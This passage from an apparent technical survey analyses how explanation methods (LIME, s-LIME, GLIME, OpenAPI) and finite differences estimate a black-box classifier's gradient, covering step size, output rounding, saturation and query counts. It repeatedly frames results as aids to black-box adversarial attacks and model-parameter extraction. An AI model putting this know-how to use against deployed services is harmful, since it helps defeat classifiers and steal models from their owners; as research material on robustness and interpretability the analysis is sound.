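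For tabular data, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from it. It then replaces each value with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the original input's value and with 0 otherwise. LIME fits the linear model to these zeros and ones, giving more weight to samples close to the input. For images, the features are superpixels, regions of similar neighbouring pixels, and a 0 means that LIME has replaced the region with a reference colour such as black.

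A coefficient in this model is the effect of a switch, so it has different units from a slope. Garreau and von Luxburg calculated what it comes to when the black box is itself linear, with slope $a_j$ for feature $j$. They assumed Gaussian training data and no regularisation, the penalty that LIME normally adds to keep coefficients small. Given enough samples, the coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j \theta_j}{\alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j)}$$

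Weighting the samples by closeness turns the sampling distribution into a narrower Gaussian, centred somewhere between the training mean and the input. $\alpha_j$ is the share of that Gaussian inside the input's bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on its density at the bin's two edges. Working through the algebra gives a simpler reading:

$$\beta_j = a_j \times (\text{mean of feature } j \text{ inside the bin} - \text{mean outside the bin})$$

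Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, but for the others the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature. For the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, whose two slopes have the same size, the coefficients are about 11.4 and $-4.1$ with a bandwidth of 1 (the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall with distance). The factor can also be negative. If the input lies in a feature's lowest bin, the feature's mean inside the bin is below its mean outside, so a positive slope produces a negative coefficient. An attacker who used the signs of LIME's coefficients for an FGSM step would push some coordinates the wrong way.

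The factor can be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth to 0.53 in the same experiment, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although its slope was still $-10$. At that bandwidth the weighted Gaussian is centred on the middle of the bin, so the values inside and outside the bin have the same mean. The coefficient changes sign as the bandwidth passes through this value.

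Reducing LIME's bandwidth doesn't bring its coefficients closer to the gradient. However small the bandwidth is, the nearest possible neighbour still differs from the input by one whole switched feature. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated the sample weights for an image with 20 superpixels at LIME's default bandwidth for images, 0.25. The weight is about $10^{-70}$ for a sample with half the superpixels switched off and about $10^{-7}$ for a sample with only one switched off. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have one or none switched off, so the regularisation outweighs the data and the coefficients shrink towards zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found the same effect on a random forest that classified wines. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the tabular version of LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero, even with the binning turned off.

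Regularisation has this effect on continuous samples too. Agarwal and colleagues show that a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the slope to the error, changes the expected slope to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$. For $\Sigma = h^2 I$, this is the smoothed gradient multiplied by $h^2/(h^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the factor is about one hundredth. In exact arithmetic, the penalty preserves the gradient's direction but not its size, so a fit meant to estimate the size should omit the penalty or shrink it along with $h^2$.

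To fix this, s-LIME draws neighbours from a continuous distribution whose width is the bandwidth, and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise to the features. For images, it dims each superpixel partway towards black instead of blacking it out. Gaudel and colleagues show that if the model is differentiable and the number of features in the explanation is not limited, the slope tends to the gradient as the bandwidth goes to zero. For images, this is the gradient with respect to the brightness of each superpixel. By the chain rule, each component is the sum, over the pixels in the superpixel, of the pixel's value times its partial derivative. The fit therefore has far fewer unknowns than there are pixels, but it recovers only a coarse summary of the pixel gradient.

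$R^2$ measures the quality of the fit as the share of the variation in the nearby outputs that the linear model accounts for. A model that scores 0 fits no better than a constant. For a ResNet, a deep neural network, trained on the FordA time series, the average $R^2$ rose from 0.10 with LIME to 0.73 with s-LIME, each at its best bandwidth. For a small network on medical data, it rose from 0.72 to 0.97. For the image network VGG16 on handwritten digits, it was 0.57 with LIME and 0.56 with s-LIME. Each method was scored on its own neighbours, so part of the improvement may come from s-LIME fitting a region that is easier to fit.

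GLIME is a more general framework. Tan and colleagues observe that a weighted fit to samples from one distribution is equivalent to an unweighted fit to samples from another, whose density is proportional to the original density times the weight. Sampling directly from the second distribution avoids collecting thousands of points with almost no weight. With Gaussian noise on the raw pixels, no weights and no penalty, GLIME returns the same slope as SmoothGrad, and this slope approaches the plain gradient as the sampling radius shrinks to zero. LIME's samples are far from that limit. On ImageNet, their typical distance from the original image was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector.

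A version of GLIME that keeps LIME's on-off superpixels gave consistent explanations from 200 to 400 samples at the default bandwidth, while LIME's were still inconsistent with more than 2,000. But under the published formula, this version switches off each superpixel with probability $1/(1 + e^{16})$, or about 1 in 9 million. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly all the samples were copies of the original image, and the runs would agree because their data were almost identical. The comparison is more informative at larger bandwidths, where LIME was also less stable, but by a smaller amount.

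Some explanation methods describe the nearby decision boundary instead of the slope at the input. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *ABLE* that when the input is far from the boundary, the slope there may suggest quite a different direction from the one the boundary takes. Their method starts from noisy copies of the input, pushes each across the boundary and back, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie close to the boundary on opposite sides. On six tabular datasets and three kinds of network, it imitated the model more faithfully than LIME, GLIME and two other variants in 16 of 18 cases. Because its coefficients describe the boundary, they can disagree with the gradient at the input even when both are accurate.

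### ReLU networks: exact inside a patch, mixed across a kink

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, t)$. Each unit either passes on the number it receives or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the logits of a network made of ReLUs and linear layers are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into patches, each with a different linear function, and the logits have kinks where the patches meet.

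The softmax bends this linear function, so the probabilities still curve within a patch, but the logit differences recovered from them do not:

$$\ln \frac{p_c(x)}{p_{c'}(x)} = z_c(x) - z_{c'}(x) = D \cdot x + B$$

Here $D$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If an attacker fits the linear model to this log ratio, $d + 1$ points in general position inside one patch give $D$ exactly. As long as every point stays inside the patch, the radius does not matter, there is no curvature error, and the smoothed gradient equals the gradient at the point.

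The fit behaves differently when the cloud reaches a kink. Take a single coordinate $t$ and the logit difference $m(t) = t + 2\max(0, t - 0.1)$, which has slope 1 below $t = 0.1$ and slope 3 above it. The input is at $t = 0$. By Stein's lemma the expected slope is the average of 1 and 3, weighted by the share of the cloud on each side of the kink:

| Sampling radius $h$ | Share of the cloud beyond the kink | Expected slope |
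|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 46% | 1.92 |

Finite differences also mix the slopes, but in proportions that depend on how much of a line segment lies on each side of the kink. A forward difference with $h = 0.2$ gives a slope of 2, because half of its segment lies beyond the kink, and a central difference gives 1.5.

Whether this mixing matters depends on how the slope will be used. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves at this exact input needs the value 1. For an attacker who plans to move the input by 0.5, most of the step lies beyond the kink, so a slope of 1.6 or 1.9 better predicts how the output will change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that FGSM steps on real networks leave the linear region they start in, so the exact local gradient is probably not the ideal direction for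 a long step.

Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, wanted the exact slope of the patch, and built a method called OpenAPI to find it from queries alone. The difficulty is that nobody outside the model knows where the patches end. OpenAPI proceeds as follows:

1. Query $x$ and $d + 1$ random points from a cube of size $r$ centred on $x$. The first cube has $r = 1$, the full range of a pixel.
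2. For the class $c$ being explained and each other class $c'$, write down one equation per point, $\ln(p_c/p_{c'}) = D \cdot a + B$, where $a$ is the point. This gives $d + 2$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns, the $d$ entries of $D$ and the constant $B$.
3. If the equations for every $c'$ have a solution, return it.
4. Otherwise halve $r$, draw new points and try again.

The method needs $d + 2$ equations because $d + 1$ equations have an exact solution even if the points come from several patches. Cong and colleagues prove that if even one point lies in a patch with a different linear function, the probability that this solution is right for every pair of classes is zero. They also prove that if $d + 2$ equations have a solution, it is the true one with probability 1.

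This holds because any $d + 1$ of the $d + 2$ points determine a single candidate for $D$ and $B$. If the remaining point's patch has different values of $D$ and $B$, its linear function agrees with the candidate only on a hyperplane, or nowhere. A point drawn at random from a cube has probability zero of landing on a given hyperplane. So if the remaining point satisfies its equation, its patch has the same $D$ and $B$ as the candidate, with probability 1. The same argument applies to every point, including $x$.

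The researchers tested OpenAPI on 784-pixel pictures of digits and clothing. The targets were ReLU networks with three hidden layers and logistic model trees, which are decision trees with a separate logistic regression in each leaf. The researchers had the parameters of both kinds of model, so they could compare the estimates with the true slopes. OpenAPI's samples always ended up inside a single patch, and it had the smallest error of the methods tested. It averaged 10.3 rounds on the clothing network and 10.8 on the digit network. By the tenth round, $r$ has shrunk to 1/512, which is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, so an interface that accepts only ordinary image files couldn't receive such points.

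Each round needs 785 new queries, so one image takes more than 8,000. Central differences along every pixel take 1,568. With a fixed step of 0.0001, their query points crossed into another patch for only 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits on the same networks. A small fixed step therefore usually stays inside the patch too, but the extra queries make it possible to detect when it doesn't.

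No fixed step is safe for every input, because $x$ can lie arbitrarily close to a kink and the number of patches can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units. Gaudel and colleagues found that the best bandwidth for a ResNet trained on another set of time series was 0.0001 for one input, 0.003 for a second and 0.02 for a third.

The proofs also assume that the scores are exact. If the classifier rounds its outputs, the $d + 2$ equations will usually disagree even inside a single patch, so the test for agreement needs some tolerance. A very small cube is also a problem because the outputs barely differ across it. Cong and colleagues found that the fixed-radius methods lost accuracy again at extremely small radii. A version of LIME with a ridge penalty did especially badly and returned a nearly constant function, as expected from the factor $h^2/(h^2 + \lambda)$.

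Recovering patches one at a time can also be a step towards recovering the whole network. Cong and colleagues mention reverse engineering as future work, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov pursued it in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their approach relies on kinks, the points where one unit switches on or off, which are best avoided when fitting a local model. If the unit is in the first layer, the slope changes at the kink by a multiple of that unit's weights, so subtracting the slope on one side from the slope on the other gives the weights up to a scale factor. With enough kinks, an attacker can recover the first layer and then each deeper layer in turn, ending up with a copy of the model's parameters.

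### Decision forests: flat almost everywhere

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and a forest averages the scores of many trees. Both models' scores are constant between thresholds, so a narrow fit returns a slope of zero. Gaudel and colleagues report that s-LIME returns zero slopes on forests when its bandwidth is small enough, and suggest using a larger bandwidth or a rule-based explanation.

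A wider fit to a tree returns a nonzero slope, even though the tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fitted slope is $\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$, which is the gradient of the average score over the Gaussian cloud as the cloud's centre moves. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem also equates this slope with the average gradient over the cloud. They state the theorem for any function, and the version of Stein's lemma that they quote requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A tree meets that condition, but the second equality relies on integration by parts, which fails at the tree's jumps. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, would therefore return zero at every radius.

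For a score that jumps by $J$ at a threshold a distance $t$ away along one feature, the expected slope in that feature is

$$w = \frac{J}{h}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $J = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the slope is below 0.0001 at $h = 0.02$, rises to 1.08 at $h = 0.05$ and 2.42 at $h = 0.1$, and falls to 0.40 at $h = 1$. It is largest when the sampling radius equals the distance to the threshold. There is no true slope for these values to converge to. They measure how much the score changes within reach of the cloud, so a slope fitted to a forest means little unless the radius comes with it. Where several thresholds are in reach, their contributions add up, and jumps in opposite directions can cancel.

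The experiments by Gaudel and colleagues suggest that a wide fit to a tree predicts the outputs poorly but can still identify the features that matter. On a diabetes dataset, s-LIME's best average $R^2$ was 0.46 for a decision tree and 0.62 for a random forest, compared with 1.00 for logistic regression. Yet its explanations of the tree included 95% of the features that mattered, and 81% of the features they listed were correct. The tree's explanations were much worse on Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, where they included 66% of the features that mattered and only 25% of the features they listed were correct. An attacker could use such a slope to decide which features to change, but would have to query the classifier to find out how far to change them.

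In the logistic model trees that Cong and colleagues used, the log ratios are linear inside each leaf, so OpenAPI can recover a nonzero slope. At the edge of a leaf, the log ratios can jump as well as bend, and the jump can easily affect the fitted slope more than the true slope does. A jump of 0.5 at a distance of 0.01 from the input adds about 12 to the fitted slope when $h = 0.01$.

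## Step size and the precision of the outputs

Even for a smooth classifier, the accuracy of a fitted slope depends on how precisely the classifier returns its scores. Ilyas and colleagues note that a smaller step makes the estimate more accurate but less reliable. Reducing the step size $h$ reduces the error from curvature, but dividing by a smaller $h$ magnifies any error in the outputs.

### Curvature error and output error

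Let $f(t)$ be the exact output after a move of distance $t$ along one coordinate axis. Taylor's formula with its remainder term is

$$f(h) = f(0) + h f'(0) + \frac{h^2}{2} f''(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is some point between 0 and $h$. The forward difference therefore equals $f'(0) + \frac{h}{2} f''(\xi)$, and its curvature error grows in proportion to $h$. In the central difference the second-order terms cancel, which leaves an error of $\frac{h^2}{6} f'''(\xi)$. Halving $h$ roughly halves the first error and quarters the second.

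The error due to imprecise outputs, by contrast, can grow as the step size $h$ shrinks. If every score is within $\eta$ of its exact value, the difference between two scores can be wrong by up to $2\eta$. The forward difference divides this by $h$, giving an error of up to $2\eta/h$, and the central difference divides it by $2h$, giving an error of up to $\eta/h$.

For forward differences along the axes, $\|U^{-1}\| = 1$, so the earlier bound of Berahas and colleagues becomes

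$$\|w - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h}\right)$$

Their bound for central differences is

$$\|w - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{Mh^2}{6} + \frac{\eta}{h}\right)$$

As before, $L$ is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. $M$ is the same limit for the matrix of second derivatives.

### The best radius

The forward bound is smallest where its derivative with respect to $h$ is zero, which means $L/2 = 2\eta/h^2$. The best radius and the resulting bound are

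$$h = 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{L}}, \qquad \|w - \nabla f(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{dL\eta}$$

and the two errors contribute equally. For the central bound the condition is $Mh/3 = \eta/h^2$, so

$$h = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3\eta}{M}}, \qquad \|w - \nabla f(x)\| \le \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2}\sqrt[3]{9M\eta^2}$$

At this radius the output error is twice the curvature error.

The summary table in the paper by Berahas and colleagues gives the central radius as $\sqrt[3]{6\eta/M}$, which disagrees with the paper's text. The two errors are equal at that radius, but the bound for central differences is smallest at $\sqrt[3]{3\eta/M}$. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives a general formula for finite differences that also leads to 3 rather than 6. Using the larger radius raises the bound by only 6%.

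Moderate mistakes in $h$ generally have a limited effect on the bound. Doubling or halving the best forward radius raises the bound by 25%. For central differences, doubling raises it by 67% and halving by 42%. But a radius ten times too large multiplies the central bound by 33.

The bounds also determine how small a gradient the method can resolve. Suppose the attacker wants an error of at most $\theta$ times the gradient's length, for some $\theta$ below 1. The cosine similarity is then at least $\sqrt{1 - \theta^2}$, or 0.87 for $\theta = 0.5$. At the best radius, the bounds guarantee this if

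$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \ge \frac{2\sqrt{dL\eta}}{\theta} \ \text{(forward)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\nabla f(x)\| \ge \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt[3]{9M\eta^2}}{2\theta} \ \text{(central)}$$

For a digit with 784 pixels, take $\theta = 0.5$ and, for illustration, $L = M = 1$. If the classifier rounds its scores to two decimals, the gradient must have a length of at least 7.9 for forward differences and 1.7 for central ones. A probability rising steadily at a rate of 7.9 would go from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.13, so few inputs are likely to have a gradient that long. With 32-bit scores, the minimum lengths fall to about 0.02 and 0.0006.

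These guarantees cover the worst case, in which the error in every coordinate reaches its limit at once. A typical estimate is more accurate. The corresponding guarantee for forward estimates along Gaussian directions requires a gradient $3\sqrt{d}$ times as long, or 84 times for the digits. Some of that factor may come from the proof rather than the method.

### The running example with rounded scores

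In the running example, the true slope along the first axis is 0.75. The table gives forward differences from the origin, where the output is exactly 0.5, with and without rounding to two decimals.

| $h$ | Exact output at $(h, 0)$ | Rounded output | Slope from exact outputs | Slope from rounded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65475 | 0.65 | 0.774 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.57689 | 0.58 | 0.769 | 0.80 |
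| 0.01 | 0.50752 | 0.51 | 0.752 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.50075 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0 |

Smaller steps are always better when the outputs are exact, but with rounded outputs the largest step in the table happens to give the right answer. Rounding to two decimals gives $\eta = 0.005$, and the second derivative along this axis is at most 0.5 in size between 0 and 0.2, so we can take $L = 0.5$. The formula then gives a best radius of 0.2 and an error of at most 0.1. So 0.2 was a good choice, but getting the exact answer was partly luck. Curvature made the estimated slope too large by 0.024, and rounding 0.65475 down to 0.65 cancelled that error.

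The estimates fail at small $h$ because a slope computed from these scores must be a multiple of $0.01/h$. At $h = 0.01$, the only possible values near the true slope are 0 and 1. Below about $h = 0.0067$, the rounded output doesn't change, so the estimated slope is zero. Just above that value, the estimated slope is about 1.5, twice the true one.

Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can turn a finite difference of one score into zero but cannot flip its sign. An attack that uses only signs, such as FGSM, therefore loses some coordinates to rounding but doesn't move others the wrong way. The finite difference of a margin can have the wrong sign if the classifier rounds the two scores separately, because the rival class's rounded score may change while the top score's doesn't.

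More precise outputs allow a smaller step and a smaller error. The next table applies the formulas to the same axis, with $L = 0.5$ and $M = 4.7$, where $M$ bounds the third derivative within 0.2 of the origin.

| Precision of the scores | Best forward $h$ | Largest forward error | Best central $h$ | Largest central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Four decimals | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.0024 |
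| Six decimals | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0068 | 0.00011 |
| 32-bit numbers | 0.0005 | 0.00024 | 0.0027 | 0.00002 |

The last row includes only the rounding of the final number, with $\eta$ about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Errors that build up inside the network can be larger. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) measured how far a language model's logits shift when the hardware processes the same input in a different batch. In 16-bit formats, about half the shifts were zero because they were too small to reach the next representable number. In 32-bit arithmetic, only 5% were zero, and the 99.9th percentile of the shifts was 55 times the spacing between representable numbers. An attacker who sets $\eta$ to half that spacing would choose $h$ too small.

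*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early attack built on central differences, used $h = 0.0001$ in every experiment. With full 32-bit scores, the output error in the estimated slope is then at most about 0.0003, which is small compared with a slope of 0.75 but not with the slope for a pixel that barely affects the score. With scores rounded to four decimals, the error could reach 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the concern about numerical accuracy but say that an attack usually doesn't need an accurate gradient. That is a fair answer for the unrounded scores they used, but if the classifier rounds to a few decimals, most differences at this step size are zero and don't give even the slope's sign.

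### When the curvature is unknown

The formulas need $L$ or $M$, which an attacker doesn't have. Shi and colleagues find a suitable forward step from the outputs alone, provided that $\eta$ is known. They compute the ratio

$$r(h) = \frac{|f(4h) - 4f(h) + 3f(0)|}{8\eta}$$

With exact outputs, the numerator is about $6|f''(0)|h^2$ because the constant and linear terms cancel. Output errors can add at most $8\eta$ to the numerator, and so at most 1 to the ratio. A ratio below 1.5 means the output error may account for most of the numerator, so $h$ is too small. A ratio above 6 means curvature dominates and $h$ is too large. The procedure multiplies or divides $h$ by 4 until it has one value that is too small and one that is too large, then tries the midpoint.

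On the running example, with outputs given to two decimals, the search starts at $h = 0.082$, where the ratio is 0.25. It then tries 0.327, where the ratio is 12.5, and the midpoint, 0.204, where the ratio is 4.5. The procedure accepts the midpoint, where the slope is 0.78. This took six queries for one coordinate, so an attacker with hundreds of coordinates would probably run the search along a few directions and use the resulting $h$ for the rest.

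The precision of the input can also set a lower limit on $h$. Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a pixel cannot change by less than 1/255, or 0.0039. That is 39 times the step in *ZOO*. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found that rounding the pixels of finished adversarial examples to whole numbers lowered the success rate of 14 out of 20 open-source attack tools. In the worst cases, the rate could fall from 100% to 10%.

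Rounding affects slope estimation less, because the attacker can round each query point before sending it and use the actual displacement in the fit. Least squares works with any set of directions. In the table above, the best $h$ is below 0.0039 only for the 32-bit scores and for forward differences with six decimals.

### Saturation

Confident predictions lose precision in another way. Suppose there are two classes and the top logit exceeds the other by 20. The other class has a probability of about $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$, and the top probability is 1 minus that. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1. It stays at 1 when the input changes slightly, so its finite differences are all zero. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves more generally that once limited precision has turned the top output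 into 1, raising its logit has no further effect.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate the logit gap at which the top probability rounds to 1. It is about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. With more than two classes, the gap is the top logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other logits' exponentials. The rounding happens because the softmax denominator adds a number to 1 that is too small to change the sum at that precision.

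The rival's probability keeps its precision because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. The computer can store $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ to about seven significant digits. Its logarithm is $-20$ and the logarithm of the top probability is 0, so subtracting one from the other gives the gap.

In the running example, the gap at the input $(0, -10)$ is 20. After a step of 0.1 along the first axis, the top probability is still 1, while the rival's falls from $2.06 \times 10^{-9}$ to $1.51 \times 10^{-9}$. The gap computed from the logarithms rises from 20 to 20.31, a slope of 3.1. The true slope is 3, and the difference is ordinary curvature error.

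This works until the rival's probability becomes too small to store. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) puts the limit at a gap of 103.3 for 32-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers, the limit is 16.6. 32-bit numbers start to lose digits earlier, at a gap of about 88.

Classifiers can reach such gaps without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained networks to tell filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and $-48.6$, and the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. For another, with logits of 18.5 and $-18.1$, the rival class still had a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$. One network, trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, gave a zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles in the test. Even when it could change each pixel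 by its full range, a stronger version of PGD failed on every image if it followed the cross-entropy loss, but succeeded on every image if it followed the logit margin. These white-box attacks had access to the logits. A black-box attacker who receives only the probabilities 1 and 0 cannot switch to the logit margin.

The logarithm helps only if the service returns the small scores unrounded. If the service rounds to six decimals, it returns a rival's score of $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ as 0, which has no logarithm. Taking logarithms also turns an error of $\eta$ in a probability $p$ into an error of about $\eta/p$. A score of 0.01 rounded to two decimals could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so its logarithm could be off by up to 0.7.

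Logarithms can also remove curvature, which helps when scores are not close to 0 or 1. In the running example the log ratio of the two probabilities is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1^2$, whose third derivatives are zero, so a central difference has no curvature error at any radius. At $h = 0.5$ the probabilities rounded to two decimals are 0.85 and 0.22, and their central difference is 0.63, well below the true slope of 0.75. The log ratios computed from the same rounded scores give a slope of 3.00, which becomes 0.75 when multiplied by the sigmoid's slope of 0.25. This accuracy is partly luck, since rounding could have moved the 3.00 by about 0.07, but the error would still have been much smaller than with the raw probabilities. A real network's log ratios have kinks, so the radius must still be limited.

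Chen and colleagues took logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives one class a far higher score than the rest. They call this step essential to their attack.

### Rounding and random noise

A deterministic classifier that receives the same input twice returns the same score with the same rounding error. Averaging a thousand repeats therefore gives no more information than one query.

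Independent random noise behaves differently, whether it comes from the hardware or the service adds it on purpose. If each answer carries noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the average of $m$ answers has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{m}$. For a central difference with $m$ answers at each of its two points, the noise in the slope has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{h\sqrt{2m}}$$

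With $s = 0.005$ and $h = 0.1$, this is 0.035 with one answer at each point and 0.0035 with 100 answers at each point, which takes 200 queries.

Averaging doesn't reduce the curvature error, so getting the most from extra answers also requires a smaller $h$, which cancels part of the noise reduction. Replacing $\eta$ with $s/\sqrt{m}$ in the earlier formulas shows that the total error at the best radius falls as $m^{-1/4}$ for forward differences and $m^{-1/3}$ for central ones. Halving the error takes 16 times as many answers with forward differences and 8 times as many with central ones. The bounds of Berahas and colleagues don't include this gain from averaging, because they assume that random noise always takes its worst value.

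Querying at different points can average out rounding errors to some extent. *GDNSQ* (2025), a method for training networks with low-precision numbers, relies on the observation that rounding error is spread almost evenly between minus half and plus half a unit when the inputs are sufficiently varied. Its standard deviation is then 0.29 units, or 0.0029 for outputs rounded to two decimals. The errors depend on the input, so averaging is less dependable than it would be with random noise.

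In the running example, central differences from rounded scores at $h$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 give slopes of 0.80, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.73. A least-squares line through all eight points has a slope of 0.743. The points have to be far enough apart for their rounded scores to differ. The classifier would return 0.50 for all eight points if they were within 0.001 of the origin.

Some low-precision hardware and software uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) ran a small language model with 32 random seeds to separate error that varies between runs from error that remains after averaging. It ran the model only once with ordinary rounding, since every repeat would have been identical.

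A classifier that rounded its final scores this way would reveal more about the slope than one that always rounded to the nearest value. In the running example at $h = 0.01$, it would return the exact score of 0.5075 as 0.51 about three times in four and as 0.50 otherwise. Averaging 1,000 answers would estimate the slope with a standard deviation of about 0.014, whereas rounding to the nearest value gives a slope of 1.0 every time.

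## How many queries a useful estimate needs

Even with a well-chosen radius and precise outputs, an estimate can be poor if it uses too few queries. We can isolate this effect by assuming that the outputs are exact and that $f$ is linear across the query points, so each finite difference equals $u_i \cdot \nabla f$. Each direction then requires one query in addition to the query at $x$, or two queries if the attacker uses mirrored pairs.

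### Why an arbitrary gradient takes about d queries

With fewer than $d$ directions, infinitely many gradients fit the outputs equally well. In the worst case, the true gradient is perpendicular to every direction tried, and the attacker measures only zeros. Only $d$ independent directions rule this out. Berahas and colleagues likewise point out that finite differences and interpolation cannot guarantee any accuracy with fewer than $d$ directions.

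The worst case is unlikely when the directions are random, so the average case matters more. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and is equally likely to point any way. The $k$ slopes determine its projection onto the space the directions span. The rest of the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere in the other $d - k$ dimensions, so a guess about it is as likely to worsen the estimate as to improve it. The best estimate of the direction is therefore the projection, which the minimum-norm fit returns.

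The squares of the gradient's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. One measured direction therefore captures $1/d$ of the squared length on average. Choosing the next direction in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the unmeasured part still has no preferred direction, and a new perpendicular direction again captures $1/d$. After $k$ directions the squared length of the projection averages $k/d$. For a gradient of length 1, the length of the projection is also its cosine similarity to the gradient, so a typical value is

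$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

and no method can have a higher average.

The gradients of real classifiers have some structure that attacks can use to save queries, but they lack the most convenient kind, sparsity. If only a few numbers in the gradient were far from zero, compressed sensing could recover it from far fewer than $d$ slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images in three bases (pixels, wavelets and principal components) and found none in which a few components accounted for most of the gradient.

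### The cosine similarity of a random-direction average

The random-direction average uses the same slopes less efficiently. Turn the coordinate axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, which is allowed because Gaussian directions have no preferred axis. If the gradient has length $G$, a single direction $u$ gives the estimate

$$G\,u_1 u = G\,(u_1^2,\; u_1u_2,\; \dots,\; u_1u_d)$$

Its average is $(G, 0, \dots, 0)$, which is correct. The variance of $u_1^2$ is 2, and each of the other $d - 1$ products has a variance of 1, so the total variance is $(d+1)G^2$. Averaging over $k$ directions divides this by $k$:

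$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \nabla f\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{k}\,\|\nabla f\|^2$$

Berahas and colleagues arrive at the same formula. The squared length of $\hat g$ averages this variance plus $\|\nabla f\|^2$, while the inner product of $\hat g$ with the gradient averages $\|\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives a typical cosine similarity of

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{k + d + 1}}$$

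The table shows the results of both formulas for Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input coordinates. The relative error is the length of the estimate's error divided by the length of the gradient.

| Directions $k$ | Cosine, minimum-norm fit | Cosine, random-direction average | Relative error, minimum-norm fit | Relative error, random-direction average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 1.00 | 52 |
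| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.98 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 0.521 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
| 268,203 | 1 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the attacker uses 100 queries in mirrored pairs, they cover only 50 directions and the cosine falls to 0.014. With 100 random directions, the minimum-norm value varies by only about 7% either way between draws.

The gap between the two estimators grows as $k$ approaches $d$ because random directions overlap. Averaging leaves an error from this overlap however small the radius, while solving the equations corrects for it.

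An attacker can estimate the gradient's length with far fewer queries than its direction. The squared slope along a Gaussian direction averages $\|\nabla f\|^2$, so the mean of $k$ squared slopes estimates the squared length, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the true value. For 100 directions this is 14%, whatever the dimension $d$. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, which introduced NES to this field, contains a similar bound in which the number of directions doesn't depend on $d$. The paper states the bound for the length of the NES estimate, but it applies to the list of measured slopes. With 100 directions on Inception v3, the NES estimate is about 52 times too long. A bound on length also wouldn't limit the error in direction.

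### Why two papers reach opposite conclusions

Berahas and colleagues find that random-direction methods need more samples than interpolation to reach the same accuracy, and conclude that these methods have no advantage in standard optimisation. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Prior Convictions*, call least squares optimal and NES essentially equivalent to it. The bottom row of the table supports Berahas and colleagues, and the top row supports Ilyas and colleagues.

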